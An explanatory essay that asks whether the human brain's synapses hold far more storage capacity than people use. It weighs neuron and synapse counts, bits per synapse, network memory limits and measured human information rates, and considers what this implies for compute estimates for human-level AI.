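# Is the brain's connectome larger than its cognition needs? Neural capacity, the efficiency of neural software, and compute estimates for human-level AI

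## What would it mean for the brain's connectome to be too large?

A brain's connectome consists of its neurons and the synapses through which they pass signals to one another. The human connectome has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and on the standard account people learn mainly by changing the strengths of these synapses. By simple counts, they could hold about ten thousand times more information than a person seems to learn in a lifetime. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run, so we might expect natural selection to have reduced such a large surplus.

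Perhaps one side of the comparison is badly wrong. Perhaps the extra synapses do something besides store knowledge, such as make learning faster. Or the human brain may be bigger than human thinking requires, in which case a machine might match it with much less capacity. Much depends on what "too large" means and how reliable the counts are.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives signals mostly through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a separate fibre, the axon. The axon carries spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second and occur either in full or not at all. According to *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay on how close the brain comes to physical limits, the fastest neurons fire around a thousand spikes per second, while the average synapse handles only about one event every two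 seconds.

At a typical synapse, a gap of about 20 to 40 nanometres separates the two neurons. When a spike reaches the end of the axon, small packets there release a chemical into the gap, which slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. If enough increases arrive close together, that neuron fires its own spike. Synaptic strength is the size of the voltage change that a single spike produces, and it increases roughly with the physical size of the synapse. The Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* reports that the largest synapses are 60 times the size of the smallest, and that most are small.

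Fornito describes a connectome as a wiring diagram in *How Do Connectomes Contribute to Human Cognition?*. A bare wiring diagram shows only which neurons connect to which. Questions about memory need a broader definition that includes the strengths of the connections, since two brains with the same wiring but different strengths would behave differently. Even with the strengths included, the connectome does not fully determine what the brain does. Fornito compares the connectome to a scaffold on which groups of cells form short-lived coalitions.

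Every figure for the human connectome is an extrapolation from samples, because researchers have complete maps only for small animals. One is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections (Nowinski, 2024, *On human nanoscale synaptome*). The fruit fly map described in Scientific American has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Nowinski cites an estimate that imaging a whole human brain with the method used for the fly would take 17 million years, although newer X-ray techniques may reduce this to a few years.

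### How many neurons, and how many synapses?

For decades textbooks said that the human brain had 100 billion neurons. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls asking senior neuroscientists about this figure in 2007. Most thought the matter settled, and none could name an original source. Her group turned each region of a brain into a uniform suspension and counted the cells in samples of it, identifying neurons by a protein that most of them carry and other cells lack. Four male brains had an average of 86 billion neurons, which is now the standard figure.

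Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated how precisely a sample of four brains can estimate the average for people in general. The four counts had a standard deviation of 8.1 billion neurons. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is that figure divided by the square root of the sample size, times 3.18 (the multiplier for a sample of four), or about 13 billion either way. The true average for men could therefore lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same technique on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Goriely concludes that the number is unknown. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure and stresses how hard post-mortem work on human brains is, though he too recommends using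 the figure with caution. Goriely seems right about the statistics, but the disputed estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is very little compared with a ten-thousand-fold gap.

Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a compact structure at the back of the head best known for its role in coordinating movement. It has 69 billion neurons in a tenth of the brain's mass. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part that handles most of perception, language and planning, makes up 82 per cent of the mass but has only 16 billion neurons, or 19 per cent of the total. The rest of the brain has less than one per cent of the neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, compares three studies of the cortex and reports that neuron counts in healthy people varied by 100 per cent or more within each study.

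Counting synapses requires an electron microscope. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) describes the basic method, which is to measure synapse density in small blocks of tissue and multiply it by the volume of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up nearly all of the human cortex. The average for five young men was 164 trillion synapses. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) rounds the total to 150 trillion, or about a trillion per cubic centimetre of cortex.

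Two other estimates of the number of synapses in the cortex differ sixfold. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, gives 360 trillion, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but includes a warning that the source cited for the per-neuron figure does not contain it. AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasting, lists 60 trillion. It also notes that Wikipedia had applied a common figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron to the whole brain, although that figure is for the neocortex. Multiplying it by the 20 billion neurons in the neocortex gives 140 trillion synapses, while multiplying it by all 86 billion neurons in the brain, most of which are in the cerebellum, gives 600 trillion. Synaptic density also changes with age: *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* reports that it peaks in that region between the ages of one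 and two, at about 50 per cent above the adult average.

The usual figure of 100 trillion (10^14) synapses is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It covers the whole brain, yet it is smaller than the direct counts for the neocortex alone. Nowinski takes the lowest and highest estimates in the literature, from 30 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each to 138 billion with 30,000 each, and halves the products because each synapse connects two neurons. The results range from 15 trillion to about 2,000 trillion synapses. Miscounting alone cannot explain the ten-thousandfold surplus, which would still be about 1,500-fold with the lowest count and would grow to about 200,000-fold with the highest.

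### Three ways of being too large

Information is measured in bits. The number of bits in a choice is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely alternatives. A coin toss has two outcomes and carries one bit. A symbol from an alphabet of 32 carries five bits, because 2⁵ = 32. Two such symbols allow 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations and carry 5 + 5 = 10 bits. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, which is roughly one choice among 1,024 equally likely options every second.

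Suppose, for simplicity, that each synapse can only be weak or strong. Each synapse then stores one bit, and 10^14 synapses store 10^14 bits. The connectome's state space, the set of all its possible settings, has 2^(10^14) members, a number with about 30 trillion digits.

The brain might be called "too large" because it has vastly more possible states than it will ever use, but so does almost anything with more than a few dozen parts. A brain that entered a new state every millisecond for eighty years would pass through about 2.5 trillion states. A row of 42 on-off switches has more possible states than that. Unused states result from combining parts, and they don't show that any part is superfluous.

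A more interesting claim is that the brain has more storage than there is knowledge to store. The factor of ten thousand comes from this comparison of bits with bits. Another claim is that the brain performs more computation than its tasks require, so that fewer operations per second would be enough to see, speak and plan just as well.

A mobile phone shows that surpluses of possible states, storage and computation are different things. A phone with 128 gigabytes of memory, about 10^12 bits, can be filled with photographs, leaving no spare storage, even though its owner will never see more than a minute fraction of the states its memory could hold. If the owner then deletes nearly all the photographs and starts a video call that stutters because the processor can't keep up, the phone has a huge surplus of storage but a shortage of computation. A phone with full memory and an idle processor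 has spare computation but no spare storage.

The phone analogy fails in one important way, because a synapse both stores and processes information. In a phone, separate components do these jobs, so one can shrink the memory without changing the processor. A synapse keeps a strength and applies it to every spike that arrives, which *Brain Efficiency* treats as roughly equivalent to one multiplication, or at most a handful of simple operations. A synapse that the brain does not need as memory might still be necessary for the calculation. Even if the brain has ten thousand times more storage than it needs, that does not by itself show that it computes ten thousand times more than it has to.

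People can also disagree about what to compare the storage with. *Brain Efficiency* compares it with all the sensory input a person receives over a lifetime, finds that the two roughly match, and calls this "probably not a coincidence". The large surplus appears when one compares storage with the far smaller amount that people demonstrably retain. Both comparisons could be numerically correct, because a brain whose capacity matches its sensory input may still be much too large for the knowledge it ends up with.

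### Neural hardware and neural software

Neural hardware consists of the neurons, synapses and wiring, along with their speed, noise and energy use. Neural software runs on this hardware and consists of the rules by which synapses change during learning and the procedures a person has learned. Two people might add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways. One adds them in order, which takes 99 additions. The other notices that the numbers form fifty pairs that each sum to 101, and does a single multiplication. Their neurons may be equally fast and reliable, but the first person does far more work to get the same answer.

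The boundary between hardware and software is less clear in a brain than in a computer, where one can copy a program from one machine to another. As far as anyone knows, a brain stores its learned procedures in the strengths of its synapses and has no separate copy. A synapse is therefore a piece of hardware whose current strength is a small part of the software.

This distinction matters because good hardware can run poor software. *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical minimum of energy for a device of its size, but explicitly excludes the efficiency of its software. If the essay is right about energy, a brain could spend close to the least possible energy on each operation and still perform a great many operations that a better procedure would avoid. "Too large" is also ambiguous here, because a connectome may be no larger than its own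 learning rules and procedures require but much larger than the best possible software would need for the same tasks.

AI forecasters care about this question because many of their estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI start from an estimate of the brain's computation. If much of that computation is unnecessary for thinking, human-level AI may need less computing power than those forecasts imply.

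## How much information could the connectome hold?

### Counting states and counting bits

If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons is modeled as a switch that is either firing or silent, recording the brain's state at any instant takes one bit per neuron. That is 86 billion bits, or about 11 gigabytes. The number of possible states is 2^(86 billion), which has about 26 billion digits. Anything a person could learn in a lifetime seems negligible compared with that number, but specifying any one of the states still takes only 11 gigabytes.

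In an online discussion titled *If neocortex represent SDR, then why it has 25 billion neurons?*, someone asks why the brain needs so many neurons when a modest group, with only a few active at a time, already allows astronomically many combinations. Another participant answers that 32 bytes of computer memory have 2^256 possible states, yet computers need gigabytes, because a couple of paragraphs of text can take up more than a kilobyte. The number of situations one might want to remember grows just as fast as the number of states, because each independent feature of a situation multiplies the possibilities.

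A pack of 52 cards can be in about 2^226 different orders, so its order can hold about 226 bits. According to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a memory champion in 2018 needed 12.74 seconds to study the order of a shuffled pack. The champion learned all 226 bits, so the pack had no unused capacity. Comparing states instead of bits would make the pack seem far larger than necessary, because the champion used only one of the 2^226 possible orders.

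An estimate of capacity should count the information stored in synaptic strengths, which hold what people know and survive a night's sleep, rather than patterns of firing, which last only milliseconds. The theory of synaptic storage is less mature than the theory of firing. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) points out that no framework existed for measuring the information in a network's connections, and derives one for a simple class of network. The usual, cruder approach is to estimate how many bits one synapse can hold and multiply by the number of synapses.

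### How precisely does a synapse keep its strength?

A synapse with 26 distinguishable strengths can hold log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. It is hard to tell how many strengths are distinguishable, because two strengths count as different only if the brain can set them precisely enough to keep them apart. The ideal test would be to give two synapses exactly the same history of signals and see how similar their strengths become.

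In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) realised that brains already contain such pairs, because an axon sometimes makes two synapses on the same dendrite. They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, from electron microscope images. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses. They used the volume of the spine head, the small bulb on the dendrite where the synapse sits, as a proxy for strength. The block yielded ten suitable pairs, and tissue from two other rats yielded seven more.

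The two members of a pair were nearly the same size. The typical standard deviation within a pair was 8.3 per cent of the pair's mean size, and the paper estimates a one in 5,000 chance that 17 random pairs would match so closely. It counts two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer would assign a spine to the correct one 69 per cent of the time. With 8.3 per cent variation, each size must be about 17 per cent larger than the one below it, and about 26 such steps cover the sixtyfold range from the smallest spine heads to the largest. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold matters little.

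Multiplying 4.7 bits by 10^14 synapses gives about 5 × 10^14 bits, or nearly 60 terabytes. Bartol and colleagues regard the 4.7-bit figure as a lower bound, since measurement error would make the synapses in each pair look less alike than they are. The total for the brain is closer to an upper bound on what synaptic sizes can store, because it assumes that every synapse is this precise and can vary in size independently of the others.

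The measurement has held up fairly well. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the hippocampal block with a method that sorts the observed spines into bins and ignores gaps where no spines occur. It found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits, with the lower figure accounting for some sizes being more common than others. The old method was very sensitive to outliers. Adding one unusually large spine from an earlier sample would have raised its count from 26 sizes to 39, but raises the new count only from 24 to 25.

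It is much less clear that other synapses are as precise. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, applied the original method to another part of the rat hippocampus and got 2.7 bits. After electrical stimulation that strengthened the pathway, the figure rose to 3.7 bits. Even 2.7 may be too high, because in the unstimulated tissue, synapses with a shared history were no more alike than random pairs. Both varied by 46 per cent. The formula uses only this variation and the range of sizes, so it would have given 2.7 bits even if history had no effect on size. With the newer method, *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* gives 2 bits for the same region.

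The best evidence for the human brain comes from Karbowski and Urban (2023), *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*. They collected published measurements of spines from several mammals, including humans, and estimate that a spine's volume or surface area carries between 2 and 3.5 bits. That is close to the most it could carry at its average size, and limited space and energy in the brain keep that average size down.

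*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) suggests an even lower figure, based on mouse visual cortex. The researchers mapped the connections among 334 neurons of one type and found 160 cases in which one cell made exactly two synapses on another. The synapse sizes fitted a model with a two-valued part, small or large, and a continuous part. Within a pair, only the two-valued parts agreed closely. If shared history sets only the two-valued part, such a synapse stores at most about one bit from experience, and the rest of the variation is noise for memory. But the two-valued pattern disappeared when the researchers included a broader range of cortical synapses. The two synapses in a pair were also typically tens of micrometres apart, often on different branches, while those in Bartol and colleagues' pairs were within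 a few micrometres of each other. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* still treats it as an open question whether real synapses change gradually or jump between a few states.

Synapses can also store information in which neurons they connect. If a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 neurons, the choice of partner would add at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten, bits. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* assumes that strength and wiring together provide 5 to 10 bits per synapse, then divides by ten to allow for redundancy, leaving roughly one bit. Its total is 10^15 bits because it assumes 10^15 synapses, ten times the usual count. A synapse therefore holds between one and about ten bits, depending on what is included. Lowering the figure from 4.7 bits to one would reduce a ten-thousandfold surplus to about two-thousandfold.

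### Not every setting makes a working brain

If every excitatory synapse in a brain were as large as possible, each spike would trigger many more, probably causing a seizure. Most random combinations of synapse sizes would presumably be useless for other reasons. Bromer and colleagues found evidence of one constraint on these combinations. After stimulation, some synapses had grown and others had shrunk, but the total synaptic area per micrometre of dendrite stayed the same.

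Fixing the total synaptic area on a stretch of dendrite reduces its capacity surprisingly little. If the stretch has 50 synapses, the first 49 can still vary in size, and their sizes determine the size of the last one, so the constraint removes about one fiftieth of the information.

Text shows the same thing on a larger scale. A file of 1,000 characters normally takes up 8,000 bits, which allows 2^8,000 possible files. English is so predictable that it carries only about one bit per character, so roughly 2^1,000 of those files, or one in 2^7,000, are sensible English. A rule that allowed only English would exclude almost every possible file, yet it would reduce the file's capacity only by a factor of eight.

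The same kind of restriction could explain a ten-thousandfold gap only if the need for a working brain determined 99.99 per cent of the connectome's bits in advance. A fixed total area per stretch of dendrite determines a far smaller share.

### How much can a network get back out?

So far the count has assumed an observer who can inspect every synapse under a microscope. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* stresses that this is different from how much a network can store and reliably retrieve through its own spikes. A synapse often fails to release its chemical when a spike arrives (though small, noisy synapses may still be the efficient choice), so one spike reveals little about the synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten needs 1,306 spikes to average out this noise to the precision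 they measured, or about 22 minutes at one spike per second.

The best-known model of retrieval is the Hopfield network, in which every model neuron connects to all the others and has the value +1 or −1. Storing a pattern raises the weight (connection strength) between each pair of neurons whose values in the pattern match, and lowers it between each pair whose values differ. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection changes according to whether the two neurons it joins are active together. Recall starts from a damaged version of the pattern. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total as its new value, and after a few rounds the network ideally settles into the original pattern.

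All the patterns share the same weights, so they interfere with one another. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons has stored 140 random patterns. During recall, the wanted pattern pushes each neuron towards the correct value with a strength of about 1,000 units. The other 139 patterns push in random directions and mostly cancel, leaving a typical net push of √(139 × 1,000), or about 370 units. The correct push is 2.7 times as large, so only about four neurons in a thousand take the wrong value at the first step. With many more patterns, errors would be common enough to cause further errors, and recall would fail. The limit is about 0.14 patterns per neuron, which this network has reached. Its 140 patterns contain 140,000 bits and it has about 1,000,000 weights, so it stores 0.14 bits per weight.

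This poor result could be due to the connections or to the learning rule. In the late 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner found a way to separate the two. She considered a perceptron, a single model neuron that adds up weighted inputs and gives one of two outputs. *Storage properties of a quantum perceptron* (2021) explains that she left the learning rule unspecified and asked how many input-output pairs the best possible weights could get right. Each setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a sphere. The first pair rules out half of the points, and each further pair rules out some of the rest. According to *Neural networks* (2023), if the pairs are random and the weights can vary continuously, the remaining region shrinks to nothing when there are two pairs per weight. A perceptron with 1,000 inputs can therefore learn the correct one-bit output for at most about 2,000 random inputs, or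 two bits per connection.

Gardner's limit holds even for infinitely precise weights. It also assumes that the perceptron doesn't have to tolerate errors in its inputs. If it must still answer correctly when its inputs are slightly wrong, fewer weight settings work and the capacity drops. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) works through this case.

Sparse coding, in which only a small fraction of neurons is active at once, allows a network to store many more patterns. *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system* reports that the number of retrievable patterns is proportional to the number of modifiable synapses on each neuron and roughly inversely proportional to the fraction of neurons that are active. But each sparse pattern contains less information, which is why Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary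 Synapses*, keep the number of patterns separate from the number of bits per synapse. Gardner's formula for sparse patterns, reproduced in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021), gives a limit of 1/(2f|ln f|) patterns per connection, where f is the active fraction. With 1% of neurons active, the limit is about eleven patterns per connection instead of two, but each pattern carries only about 0.08 bits per neuron, so the total is about 0.9 bits per connection.

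Sparse coding can make very simple synapses efficient. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) describes a memory network in which each weight is either on or off, and learning switches a weight on when the neurons at both ends fire together. Under ideal conditions, the network stores 0.69 bits per weight, out of a possible one bit. The patterns must be very sparse, with only about eight in a thousand neurons active.

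At the low end, *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) gives about 0.11 bits per synapse for simple Hebbian learning with continuous strengths. If the whole connectome worked like one of these models, its 10^14 synapses would store the following amounts.

| Way of storing | Bits per connection | Total bits | Loss compared with 4.7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading of every synapse's size | 4.7 | 4.7 × 10^14 | none |
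| Gardner's limit for continuous weights | 2 | 2 × 10^14 | 2.4-fold |
| On-off weights with ideal sparse coding | 0.69 | 7 × 10^13 | 7-fold |
| Hopfield network | 0.14 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 34-fold |
| Simple Hebbian learning | 0.11 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 43-fold |

The largest of these losses, 43-fold, would reduce a ten-thousandfold surplus to about 230-fold, so inefficient storage could explain up to 1.6 of the four orders of magnitude. We should not add the earlier uncertainty about synapse sizes to this, because the 43-fold loss already includes the whole drop from 4.7 bits to 0.11.

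Synapses with only a few possible strengths might lose more capacity, since each new memory partly overwrites the old ones. Barrett and van Rossum find that these synapses store about as much as continuous ones until a neuron has more than a critical number of them. Far above that number, storage in synapses with just two strengths grows only with the square root of the number of synapses. A neuron with a hundred times the critical number would then store only ten times as much as a neuron with the critical number, and the total loss could reach about 430-fold. That still leaves a surplus of more than twentyfold. This case is pessimistic, because they put the critical number close to the numbers found in real neurons.

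Most of the loss in the table comes from the learning rule. Gardner's result shows that connections with continuous weights could hold about fourteen times more than a Hopfield network stores. If the brain's learning rules are as inefficient as Hopfield's, much of the surplus is real capacity that goes unused because the neural software is poor. Researchers measure the storage of language models in the same unit, bits per adjustable connection, so their software can in principle be compared with the brain's.

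All these calculations use random, unrelated patterns. Real experiences have much in common, and a brain that recorded the common parts only once could remember many more experiences with the same number of bits. Nobody knows how close the brain's storage scheme comes to any row of the table.

### How much of its range does the brain's activity use?

Recordings of neurons seem to offer a more direct test. We can represent the activity of 1,000 neurons at any moment as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, one for each neuron's firing rate. If the point always stays within a small part of this space, perhaps most of the neurons are unnecessary.

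From the early 2000s onwards, many recordings of dozens to hundreds of neurons, in animals from locusts to monkeys, showed that a handful of components accounted for most of the activity. Perich (2026) recalls the surprise at this in *Dimensionality*, an essay on how neuroscientists use the concept. In hindsight it was to be expected, because a monkey that repeatedly reaches for one of a few targets needs little variety in its motor cortex activity. Later recordings of many more neurons in mice, including those by Stringer and colleagues, gave a different result. Perich summarises such work as showing that it takes all or nearly all of the neurons to capture the responses to stimuli fully. Activity in motor cortex also has more dimensions when an animal makes a wide variety of movements.

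Perich argues that the two sets of findings need not conflict, because "dimensionality" has several meanings. A sheet of paper folded into a crane occupies three dimensions, so its embedding dimensionality is three, but locating a point on the sheet still takes only two coordinates, so its intrinsic dimensionality is two. The dimensions in recordings from grid cells, neurons that track a rat's position, can be counted in three ways. There was one dimension for each of the more than 100 cells recorded, but the activity lay mostly within about six dimensions, and within those six it followed the surface of a doughnut, where two coordinates specify any point.

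He expects both kinds of dimensionality to turn out higher than the early experiments suggested, but takes no position on whether any particular brain region is high- or low-dimensional. He warns that a single number for dimensionality can distract researchers from the computation they want to understand.

The number of dimensions in a network's activity is an even worse guide to how much it stores. A Hopfield network that has learned 140 patterns uses all of its million weights to hold them, and its memory is full. But if an experimenter records it while it recalls just one pattern, it settles into a fixed state, and its activity looks about as low-dimensional as activity can be. A network with random weights that has learned nothing can produce activity with a great many dimensions. We have to measure what people have learned to find out how much of the connectome's capacity they use.

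## How much information do people take in, keep and act on?

Whatever people know that they were not born knowing must have come in through the senses, so measuring how fast they take in information can put an upper limit on how much they store. The ten-thousandfold surplus rests on the figure of about 10 bits per second in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, derived it from most of a century's measurements of typists, card memorisers, video-game players and others. Its reliability depends on what they count as information and what they leave out.

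### Counting the bits in behaviour

The harder it is to predict someone's next action, the more information the action carries. Entropy is the standard measure of this unpredictability, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible action and the sum runs over all of them. Four equally likely actions give 2 bits. If one of the four happens 97 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, because an observer who always guesses the common action will rarely be wrong.

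The number of bits measured in raw behaviour depends on the instrument. A camera that tracks a finger to a hundredth of a millimetre distinguishes more actions, and so records more bits, than one that tracks it to the nearest centimetre. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by considering only people with a definite task. When a typist copies a manuscript, pressing A instead of B counts as a different action, but taking 92 milliseconds over a keystroke instead of 91 counts as noise. They also subtract any unpredictability that remains for an observer who knows the manuscript and everything typed so far, because it comes from mistakes. Someone reciting random binary digits conveys one bit per digit if they are all correct, but only 0.53 bits per digit if one in ten is wrong, because a listener can't tell which ones are wrong.

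An expert typist types 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second, and since English carries about one bit per character, the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random characters, so treating every key as equally likely would give a figure several times too high. Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

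The champion who memorised a pack of cards took in 226 bits in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. Recall did not begin until five minutes after the pack first appeared, so the champion had to store the order. In another memory contest, the record holder studied pages of binary digits for five minutes and later recalled 1,467 of them, or 4.9 bits per second of study.

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with the two researchers, Meister argues that neither the fingers nor the voice tightly limits this rate. He argues from cases like blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, which separate thinking from movement because competitors first inspect the cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder needed 5.5 seconds of inspection, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with hardly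 any movement. The solving took only slightly longer.

The activities in their survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
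| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising briefly shown objects | 30 to 50 |

The highest rates are less certain than the others. The speech figure still includes much of language's redundancy, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, and it is three times their own figure for listening to English. The object figure comes from people who saw 16 drawings for half a second and could usually name two. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, two names carry 20 bits, but nobody had to sustain that rate for longer than half a second.

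The rate also seems to vary with task difficulty. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied continuous movement tasks in which people can partly anticipate what is coming. They argue that the brain handles predictable input with almost no effort, so they separated the predictable part of the response from the part that corrects errors. The error-correcting part carried more information when the task was harder. This is evidence against a fixed speed limit, but the rate could rise with difficulty and still stay within the table's range.

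### A hundred million to one

The senses deliver far more information than people act on. Cones are the light-sensitive cells that the eye uses in daylight. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it has roughly 100 distinguishable levels, and it can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives log₂(100²) × 20, or about 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in one eye can therefore transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10^9, divide it by the 10 bits per second of behaviour, and call the resulting ratio, 10^8, the sifting number.

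The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the most that the cones could transmit, given ideal input, against what people actually achieve. Real scenes are full of smooth surfaces, where neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light. The eye also discards a lot of information before it reaches the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Even under strong stimulation, with each fibre firing 50 spikes per second and each spike carrying 2 bits, the nerve transmits at most 100 million bits per second. Using the nerve's capacity instead of the cones' reduces the ratio to 10^7.

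Both ratios compare one flow of information with another, so neither measures the brain's spare storage. Similarly, if a night guard watches twenty video screens and writes one line in the logbook, we know he recorded almost nothing of what he saw, but not how many blank pages are left.

### The outer brain and the inner brain

Zheng and Meister divide the brain in two to describe this sifting. The "outer" brain, close to the senses and muscles, handles a huge number of signals at once. For example, the first visual area of the cortex has about 10,000 modules of some 100,000 neurons each, and each module analyses a small patch of the scene. The "inner" brain combines the few bits that currently matter with memories and goals, and decides what to do. It seems to do one thing at a time. People at a party can follow one conversation but not three, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves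 one after another, even though examining them all at once would be a great advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would shrink if people could have a thousand such thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't.

It makes sense for the outer brain to have a lot of neurons, because it has many patches to analyse. The number in the inner brain is harder to explain. The prefrontal cortex, which is closely involved in planning and decisions, has about a billion neurons, and a typical cortical neuron firing a few spikes per second can by itself transmit around 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of its preferred feature to within a millisecond, which suggests that the brain doesn't need so many neurons just to average out unreliable ones. Spare copies don't seem to explain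 the number either, since even a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field.

They suggest that the inner brain needs its neurons to switch between tasks. A driver looks at the road, the mirrors and the speedometer in quick succession, taking a few different bits of information from each and using them differently. Making a cup of tea involves about 45 brief subtasks. In The Transmitter, Meister proposes modelling how large a circuit would have to be to reroute information every few hundred milliseconds. Nobody seems to have done this yet, so we can't say how much of the surplus switching might explain. If he is right, many synapses in the inner brain exist to route information, and it would be a mistake to count them as unused memory.

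### How much do people keep?

People forget most of what they take in. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the cognitive psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and, after a delay, had to pick out what they had seen. These tests detect even weak memories, because a vague sense of familiarity is often enough to choose correctly. The scores give a minimum for how much information people retained, and dividing this by the study time gives a rate of roughly one or two bits per second.

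One bit per second for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years comes to about 1.5 × 10^9 bits. Landauer also allowed for forgetting, and made separate estimates from how much adults must know to do what they do. His results clustered around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. He noted that this was much smaller than the brain's capacity, and speculated that the excess capacity lets people retrieve facts so flexibly.

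Zheng and Meister calculate the most that a person could learn. They imagine someone who absorbs 10 bits every second, day and night, for 100 years, and forgets nothing. This comes to about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They add 0.8 gigabytes for everything the genome could specify, for a total of about 5 gigabytes. Their figure for synaptic capacity is 50 terabytes, about ten thousand times as much. They conclude that the brain has plenty of room to store information inefficiently or redundantly.

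The assumptions about sleep and forgetting are very generous, but the rate of 10 bits per second is less so. Several activities in their table exceed it, and at the highest value, 50 bits per second, the lifetime total would be about 20 gigabytes and the surplus about 3,000-fold. Landauer's results suggest that the original total is too high rather than too low, because people retain far less than they briefly handle.

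Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, started from language models instead of human performance. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (adjustable connections). He guessed that it could be compressed to 100 gigabytes without much loss and would still hold about a hundred times as much vocabulary, grammar, gossip and general knowledge as any human, which implies about one gigabyte for a person. He also guessed that such knowledge occupies about a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. As a check, he noted that a person who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, and that this seemed too high if anything.

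Each step in this estimate is a guess, and the result depends most on the hundredfold ratio between GPT-3 and a human. One commenter objected that the method is circular because it assumes that a language model of that size already contains everything needed for human-level language. If people know things about language that GPT-3 did not, the one-gigabyte figure is too low.

### What about people with extraordinary memories?

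In June 2024, Byrnes added a correction after a reader reminded him of memory savants, people with exceptional recall, such as Kim Peek and Solomon Shereshevsky. Peek had supposedly memorised 9,000 or even 12,000 books almost word for word. He could also memorise phone books, which are much harder to compress than ordinary prose. Byrnes estimated that remembering the books would take about 3 gigabytes, and possibly much more if Peek also remembered how the pages looked. He no longer trusted his limit of 10 gigabytes and replaced it with 100.

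That may have been an overreaction. Suppose that each of the 9,000 books has half a million characters. At one bit per character, they contain 4.5 × 10^9 bits, or just over half a gigabyte. Learning that much over fifty years would require an average of about 3 bits per second, day and night. So even if every claim about Peek's feats is true, they would fit within Zheng and Meister's lifetime limit.

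Savants are evidence of how much a brain can store, but the surplus also depends on how much an ordinary person stores. If Peek really stored many times more than most people in a brain of roughly normal size, most people have storage they don't use. His case would be evidence that some of the surplus is real and usable.

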